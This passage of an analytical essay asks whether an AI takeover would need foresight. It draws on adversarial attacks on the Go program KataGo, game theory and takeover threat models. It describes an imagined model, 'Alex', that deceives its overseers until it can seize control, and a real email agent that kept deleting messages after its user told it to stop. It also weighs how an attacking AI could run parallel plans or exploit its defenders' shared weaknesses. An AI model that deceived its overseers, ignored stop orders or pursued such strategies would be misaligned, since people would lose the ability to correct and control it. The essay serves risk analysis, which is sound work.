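The December 1985 version lets every shareholder except the raider buy new shares at half price. In an example from *The Evolution of the Poison Pill* (Anderson, 2026), a raider owns 20% of a company with 100 million shares at $50 each, a stake worth $1 billion. The other shareholders buy 320 million new shares at $25, which reduces the raider's stake to less than 5% of the company and its value to about $619 million.

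Goldsmith found a way round the first version of the pill less than a year after it appeared. This took some foresight, but he could get most of it from critics, who had been pointing out for months that the pill did nothing to a raider who put off the merger. The legal consequences were much harder to foresee. As Anderson recounts, Goldsmith's success made the pill look weak, and this seems to have been one of the court's reasons for allowing the defence, which soon became far stronger.

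Hostile acquisitions fell from almost $127 billion in 1988 to little more than $11 billion in 1990. Kahan and Rock, in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Pill*, report that people also blamed the drop on a slowing economy and the collapse of the junk bond market. By 1995, the total value of mergers had passed its 1988 peak, though most bids were now at least nominally friendly. More companies were paying executives in stock options, which gave the executives a reason to welcome a generous offer. Kahan and Rock conclude that such adaptations make the effects of a legal change very hard to predict. The poison pill has lasted, and *Shadow pills visible pill policy and firm value* (2026) describes it as giving directors a de facto veto over any hostile acquisition.

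The case supports the skeptic, but the pill was less novel than its reputation suggests. Anderson compared the texts of 3,500 pills and found that at least 73% of the first one matched an ordinary warrant agreement, a contract that gives its holder the right to buy shares at a set price. The defenders, too, had built something new from known parts. Still, a raider who knew every warrant agreement would have learned little about the few clauses that mattered, and nothing about whether a court would uphold them. Even rival lawyers misjudged how courts would rule, and one called an early version a "soon-to-be-court-vetoed sham".

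### A crude attack on superhuman Go programs

Simulating an opponent's replies does not reliably protect an agent from opponents who adapt to its plan. Programs that play the board game Go simulate replies on every move, and such opponents have still beaten them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches ahead through the promising moves. The attacking programs practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how its network would respond to any position.

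The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game while it was behind on points. The researchers blocked this trick with one fixed rule, then trained a second attacker against the repaired program. This one lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and captured the whole ring. Its win rate fell as KataGo searched more, but never below 72%:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
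|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. The attacker, by contrast, is weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often did not fall until one move before the capture. KataGo can search only so far ahead, and it uses its network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. The network misjudged rings, so for most of the game it wrongly rated those positions as winning. Simulation is only as reliable as the model it uses, and an opponent has every reason to look for that model's errors.

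KataGo's developer added practice positions containing rings, and the attacker then lost all 50 games in one test. After more training, it won 47% of its games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate (positions searched by the defender) |
|---|---|---|
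| About a year of practice that included ring positions | Luring KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% (512) |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | A new kind of ring | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| A different type of neural network | A variant of the ring | 78% (65,536) |

The first two defenders learned to beat the attacks they had practised against, then lost to new ones. The third, which had practised only against itself, lost to a variant of the old attack. Training the attacker that beat the nine-round program took less than 5% of the computing power used to train that program. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any *fixed* attack takes few resources, and they suggest defences that update the program while opponents are still probing it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a way to find an agent's weak spots without training an attacker.

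These experiments are a few years old and concern specialised programs that don't learn from one game to the next. An agent that keeps notes might not lose to the same ring twice. But a system attempting a takeover may not get a second attempt. It could be far better than people at ordinary planning and still lose to a crude response it had never had reason to consider.

An AI system could also be the attacker, with human institutions in KataGo's position. The Go attacker gained nothing from searching more than 600 positions per move, which suggests that beating a predictable opponent takes little foresight once training has found the weakness. But finding it took a huge number of games against an exact copy of the opponent, and nobody has an exact copy of a government. Developers do have exact copies of their AI systems, which gives defenders an advantage if they use those copies to look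 for weaknesses.

### Playing well without predicting the opponent

The penalty taker can deal with the keeper without predicting which way he will dive. If the kicker goes left 40% of the time, at random, the chance of a goal is 66% whichever way the keeper dives. (If the keeper dives left, it is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 90%, and if he dives right, it is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50%.) If the keeper also dives left 40% of the time, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

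In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. If the game is also balanced, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) traces this result to John von Neumann in 1928. The result considerably weakens the skeptic's argument, because an agent can store "left 40% of the time" as a habit and never think about the keeper. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) extends this approach to games far too large for a table. Its program, ReBeL, provably approximates an equilibrium in such games and plays two-player poker better than any human, although it searches as it plays.

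But the guarantee covers only the moves in the table. A corporate raider who had worked out the perfect strategy for the takeover battles of 1981 would not have accounted for the poison pill, which had not yet been invented. Winning often also doesn't prove that a player has found an equilibrium. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself, which leads to an equilibrium in idealised versions, but it still had a weakness that amateurs can learn to exploit.

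Equilibrium play is also cautious. Against the keeper who still dives left 80% of the time, it scores on 66% of kicks, when the kicker could have scored on 82%. *Bayes' Bluff* (2012) calls it a pessimistic approach because it is designed for an opponent who makes no mistakes. This is a serious drawback for the weaker side. If perfect opponents would be certain to win, every move is equally hopeless against them, and equilibrium gives no reason to prefer one.

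The chess program Leela faces this problem when it gives its opponent a large head start. In one event, it played nine titled players without one of its rooks and performed at the level of an International Master (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025). Leela plays these games by assuming an opponent who would score 50% against it with that head start. This assumption can be wrong, and Leela often allows weaker players an early draw in games it would probably have won. Strong grandmasters can also beat it in fast games when it starts without its queen and they start without a knight, though average grandmasters can't (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds*, 2026).

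An AI system that began a takeover with far fewer resources than its opponents would be in much the same position as Leela without a rook. It would have to count on people making mistakes, so it would need some idea of which mistakes they make.

### Finishing before anyone adapts

Strategic novelty is a problem only if opponents change their behaviour before the contest is over. The kicker's 82% was correct for the first penalty, so a kicker who takes only one against this keeper can trust it, because the keeper has had no chance to notice anything. Seventeen months passed between the July 1984 poison pill and the version that could stop a determined raider, and anyone who completed a takeover in that time never faced the stronger version.

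People are also often slow and divided. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set up a committee on hostile bids in 1983, and Congress considered its proposals in 1984 but did not act, according to the SEC Historical Society. The SEC then opposed the poison pill in court, as did Skadden, the law firm that later wrote the December 1985 version. Most other law firms waited for the court's ruling before recommending the pill.

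None of this saved the raiders, because a few private lawyers responded effectively while the authorities were still arguing. An agent that correctly predicted a slow official response might fail in the same way. A takeover also has to last, so people have much longer to adapt than players do in a penalty kick, unless the takeover removes their ability to adapt.

An agent could also pursue many plans at once, so that opponents who adapt to one still face the others. If ten independent plans each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. But if people have a 20% chance of noticing each plan, and noticing one leads them to stop all ten, the chance that they notice none is only 11%.

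### Is planning cheap for a language-model agent?

In an online discussion of what an AI takeover would look like, one participant argued that AI systems would naturally work this way. The participant said that chess programs can be recognized by how often they change plans, whereas people pick a simple strategy and stick to it, partly because they have to coordinate around it. Even weak AI systems have far more working memory than people, so they might follow a thousand plans at once.

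Another participant replied that this assumes planning takes little effort. Language-model agents are particularly weak at planning over the medium term and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first agents that could pose a risk might therefore plan less than people do. A third participant was considering a much stronger system, which could run a separate plan for each country, but agreed that weaker systems would probably make the first attempts.

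The second participant's side of the exchange cited Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*. They tested a language model with 70 billion parameters on a search task and on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The model did best when it planned at some intermediate rate. Planning before every action used more computing and led to worse results, and never planning also held the model back. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that part of the cost of planning comes from instability, as the agent doubles back or wavers between goals:

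cost of instability = k × f × (1 − Q)

Here f is how often the agent makes a new plan, Q is the average quality of its plans (from 0 to 1), and k is a constant. They offer this as a way of thinking about the problem and did not measure the terms.

The formula helps reconcile the two sides. When Q is close to 1, changing plans does almost no harm, so a chess program can do it on every move. When Q is low, frequent changes do real damage, but an agent that sticks to its plan is slow to respond to opponents who adapt. The disagreement is therefore largely about how good an agent's plans are, and the answer will change as models improve. The 70-billion-parameter model is well behind current ones, so its results are weak evidence of how often a frontier agent should replan.

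Paglieri and colleagues also trained a smaller model to decide when to plan. It learned to follow plans written by people and used them to reach goals it couldn't reach alone. So an agent that plans badly might do well with someone else's plan, at least until an opponent does something the plan's author didn't expect.

### Many defenders with AI of their own

A real takeover attempt would face governments, companies and individuals, many of them using AI systems themselves. Equilibrium play loses most of its appeal here because, as *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) points out, its strong guarantees disappear in games with more than two players and mixed interests. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), for example, the program DORA was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but did no better than average when it played the seven-player game alone against agents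 that had learned from human games. If all the defenders acted as one, the game would have two players again, but the AI system would then face their combined resources.

Surprise still helps an attacker, but for less time, because defenders' AI systems could notice an attack and propose a response within seconds. A person may have to approve that response, which could take much longer. Running many plans at once helps only if the attacker has more capacity than the defenders, who can run many monitors at once.

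Division among people could even help the defenders, because only one of them has to find an answer for the others to copy. Less than a month after the Delaware court approved the pill, Skadden sent its clients its own version. If 50 defenders each have an independent 5% chance of finding an effective response, there is a 92% chance that at least one will.

But the defenders wouldn't be independent if they all relied on the same AI model. Although the Go attacker trained only against KataGo, it also won 6.1% of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from game records and used it to beat Leela Zero without a computer's help. Defenders who all used copies of one model would have many more weaknesses in common than these separately trained programs did, and they would have no defence if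 that model attempted the takeover.

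## Which AI threats remain if new plans do need simulation

The best reason to think that a takeover would need foresight is probably that opponents adapt. Suppose the skeptic is right that it would need foresight, and that present AI systems simulate unfamiliar situations too badly to carry one out. That would rule out some ways AI could cause a catastrophe, but others don't depend on an AI system's foresight.

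### What a system needs before it would seek a takeover

Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He counts a system as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. Four of his conditions concern how the system acts:

- It can plan, meaning that it can search for ways to achieve an outcome, choose between them and carry one out.
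- Planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan and still produce most of its output in some other way.
- It sticks to its plan. People often fail at this, for instance when they resolve to go to the gym every day.
- Its search includes takeover plans. Someone sent to fetch coffee doesn't normally consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it.

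The system also needs goals that concern outcomes in the world and extend far enough into the future for a takeover to succeed and help achieve them. Finally, the system has to judge the takeover better than its best alternative.

The skeptical argument removes the ability to plan, at least for plans unlike any the system has met, and without the ability, planning can't drive behaviour either. It only weakens the condition about the search. A language model has read plenty of stories about AI takeovers, so it could easily consider one, but it couldn't tell which versions would work. The argument doesn't affect whether the system sticks to a plan or what its goals are. (*Two Tales of AI Takeover* raises doubts about the goals, for separate reasons.)

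A system has to meet all of Carlsmith's conditions, so removing one is enough to rule out the kind of takeover he describes. But he assumes that the system judges its own chances fairly well, and a system with poor foresight might not. He lists five factors that determine whether an attempt is worthwhile, and one simple way to combine them is to say that the system will try if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

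Here p is the system's estimate of its chance of success, A is how much it values the result, and I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. F is how much it dislikes failing, and S is the value of its best alternative. If A is 10, I is 2, F is 12 and S is 3, the system will try only if it thinks its chance is above 75%. A system that simulates badly might estimate 80% when the true chance is 1%. It would then try and almost certainly fail, possibly doing a lot of damage first. Poor foresight therefore protects much better against a successful takeover than against an attempted one.

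### Sudden takeover by one system

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that trains an AI model called Alex by rewarding it for doing well on a wide range of tasks. Alex learns to appear safe while people are in control, because that earns the most reward. The company then sets many copies of Alex to work on science and technology, and people gradually lose track of what the copies are doing. The copies seize control once they expect to succeed.

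Cotra considers this exact scenario very unlikely but expects the conclusion to hold in more realistic versions, as long as companies race ahead and take only basic precautions. The scenario also assumes that Alex is a creative planner that can apply its understanding of the world to novel problems. The skeptic denies this. If the skeptic is right, Alex may still deceive people in familiar ways that training has rewarded, but it can't work out how to overthrow them.

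Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines such a system built from a huge number of reflexes of the form "if X, then Y". It might reliably tidy a house or run someone's social media accounts. But it doesn't search for ways to reach a goal, so we shouldn't expect it to find strange new ones, or to pursue the goal reliably in novel circumstances.

How much foresight a takeover needs also depends on who is resisting it. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that most takeover stories give the AI enormous ability because they assume reasonably competent defenders. In its scenarios, people ignore early warnings, skip safety measures to save 2% of the cost, or openly help an AI whose goals are plainly bad. An AI only slightly more capable than people might succeed in such a world. One commenter replied that without superintelligence, a disaster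 that kills everyone seems a lot less likely. Human helpers could also do some of the AI's planning, which would make the takeover partly a case of people using AI to seize power.

### Many systems that fail together

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe that no single system causes. *What failure looks like* supposes that training sometimes produces systems that seek influence, because performing well is a good way to gain it. These systems make themselves useful for years. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes disruption, and a few of them stop behaving as intended. That worsens the disruption, more systems fail, and eventually people can't recover.

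The systems can do this without a joint plan, since similar systems may respond alike to the same circumstances. Suppose 100 companies each depend on an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing in a given crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail at once is less than one in ten million. If all the systems are copies of one model and fail under the same conditions, the chance that all 100 fail is 1%.

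The skeptic's premise makes this kind of breakdown more likely. Christiano expects automated systems to fail as the crisis takes them further from the situations they were trained on, and the skeptic says habits fail in the same way.

Christiano thinks this catastrophe differs from an ordinary accident mainly because it leaves behind powerful systems that still seek influence and are too sophisticated to remove. But systems that can't foresee what people will do next would be bad at holding on to power, so people could probably switch them off and rebuild, unless the breakdown had done too much damage. The skeptical argument is therefore a good reason to expect a recovery, even though it does little to rule out the breakdown.

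### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seeking power. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

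If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. Wages will shrink, and people will have less power as consumers. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop. Eventually people might be unable to get even basic necessities.

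This outcome can happen without anyone foreseeing it. Each step is an ordinary decision to buy a better product, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that society could gradually stop serving human interests even if every AI system did what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

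An earlier version of the idea, in Christiano's essay, depends on trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error can't help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody can easily measure success. Christiano expects machine learning to make us much better at pursuing what we can measure. A police force might learn to reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Trials aimed at measurable goals are a normal part of business, and people pay for them, whereas an AI system working secretly toward a takeover would risk exposure with every small trial.

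The skeptical argument lowers this risk somewhat. Kulveit and colleagues suppose that machines will outdo people at nearly all mental work, including investment and government. If machines can't handle unfamiliar situations, people will keep the jobs that involve many of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption would fail if machines remained unable to simulate the future.

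People could lose most of their influence long before machines can do everything. If only one worker in twenty still had a job that needed foresight, the state would depend very little on the other nineteen. Those who kept their jobs might be happy with the arrangement.

### People who supply the plan

People can do the planning themselves and use AI to carry it out. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They were especially worried about AI systems loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

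Coup plotters have always needed other people's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. In Singh's account, the hard part of a coup is predicting what other officers will believe. A leader whose forces consisted largely of obedient AI systems would have far fewer officers to predict. AI could therefore reduce the foresight that a coup requires, even if the AI systems had no foresight themselves.

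The skeptic can reply that a coup is full of surprises, which systems acting from habit would handle badly. The plotters would have to supervise the systems closely, and a small group can supervise only so many at once. This limits what the plotters could do, but it protects against a coup less well than soldiers who might refuse orders.

Attacks of known kinds need even less foresight, because other people have already carried them out. AI would matter here mainly if it helped people who otherwise lacked the skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, without human guidance. The researchers gave 76 of them access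 to the internet, and the other 77 access to both the internet and the leading AI models of the time.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, which is not a significant difference. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

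The trial tested models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Even if the results held for current models, they would not support the skeptic's argument about foresight, because the participants were following known methods and mostly seem to have lacked practical skill and the knowledge to spot a wrong answer.

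### Systems that foresee nothing

Some AI systems cause harm that nobody intended. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* recounts how the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory connected an AI agent to her email. The agent began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it.

Some skeptics expect larger accidents of this kind. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI. But he considers the attacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, a good example of what we should fear in the near future. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in the summer of 2026, and in Newport's view it had removed restrictions and contained the agents poorly. He predicts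 "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". One of his readers was less reassured, because large groups of agents can exploit a weakness faster than people can repair it.

A system without foresight usually doesn't resist being turned off, so most accidents should stay limited. The exceptions are systems whose first mistake can't be undone. *Slopworld 2035*, a story by a writer who generally dismisses AI doom scenarios, ends with such a mistake. A government connects an AI warning system to its nuclear weapons after the system performs well in more than a million hours of simulated tests. The system then mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. The writer thinks the story is very unlikely to come true. But the skeptic says learned habits behave this way, passing every test and then failing in a situation unlike any of them, which is a reason for *more* concern wherever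 people trust such systems with irreversible decisions.

### The threats compared

| Threat model | Does it need a new plan? | Who supplies the plan? | How much does the skeptical argument lower the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by one system | Yes | The AI system | Greatly, while systems lack foresight |
| Many systems failing together | Not for the breakdown, but probably for keeping power afterwards | Nobody at first, then the AI systems | Little for the breakdown, greatly for a permanent loss of control |
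| Gradual loss of human influence | No | Nobody | Somewhat, if people keep the work that needs foresight |
| People using AI to seize power | Partly, since coups have many precedents | The people | A little, because the AI would need supervision |
| People using AI for attacks of known kinds | No | Earlier attackers | Hardly at all |
| Accidents with systems that foresee nothing | No | Nobody | Not at all, and it may imply a higher risk |

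How much the argument lowers the overall risk depends on how someone divides that risk among these rows. Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and the argument removes nine tenths of the risk of sudden takeover and nothing else. The total falls to 2.8% for a person who attributed 8 of the 10 percentage points to sudden takeover, and to 7.3% for one who attributed 3 points to it.

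### More time and different priorities

If new plans do need simulation, the skeptic is right to rule out a sudden takeover by systems with poor foresight. That threat would give people the least chance to react, because a system like Alex behaves well until it expects to win. Systems with poor foresight would more often give themselves away with clumsy attempts and visible accidents, so we would have more time to study these failures and correct the systems that caused them.

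Priorities would also shift from detecting systems that hide long-term plans toward limiting how much power AI gives any small group. Governments and companies would need to keep enough trained staff to take back the work they automate. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

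The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policy interventions. That view is easier to defend if no AI system can plan a takeover. But people can gradually lose influence even if AI tools work as intended, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping that loss.

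More time also doesn't guarantee clearer warnings. Christiano suspected that if people became good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into doing more. In his slow scenario, people do get richer for a while and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, so decades could pass without agreement that there is a problem.

### How long the comfort lasts

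All of this holds only as long as AI systems lack foresight. Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning was producing something like her reflex-based system, but added that "present systems aren't the concern". Carlsmith thinks existing agents meet many of his conditions and that developers are working toward most of the others. Developers want to sell assistants that can design an experiment or run a company, which requires planning. The companies in Cotra's scenario try to make their models creative planners for the same reason. Current models can already forecast the behaviour of software fairly well, and training on forecasts has made them better agents.

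Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure that no present system has enough foresight for a takeover, and thinks developers have a 20% chance each year of building one that does. After three years, the skeptic should be only 46% sure that no such system exists (0.9 × 0.8³). New laws and institutions can easily take more than three years to set up.

Even if AI systems gain the foresight that new plans require, a catastrophe need not follow. Carlsmith is much less sure that a capable system would find a takeover worth attempting, unless it could succeed very easily and in many different ways. He also thinks people could get much useful work from systems that lack one or more of the conditions, such as systems that care only about the next few minutes. If the skeptic is right that a takeover needs foresight, developers could limit what their systems can foresee. But they would have to give up some of the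 most profitable uses of AI, and their competitors might not.

The other threats could also make a later takeover easier. Suppose AI systems already do work that officials have forgotten how to do. If an upgrade then gives those systems foresight, they will need much less foresight to take control than a system would need today.
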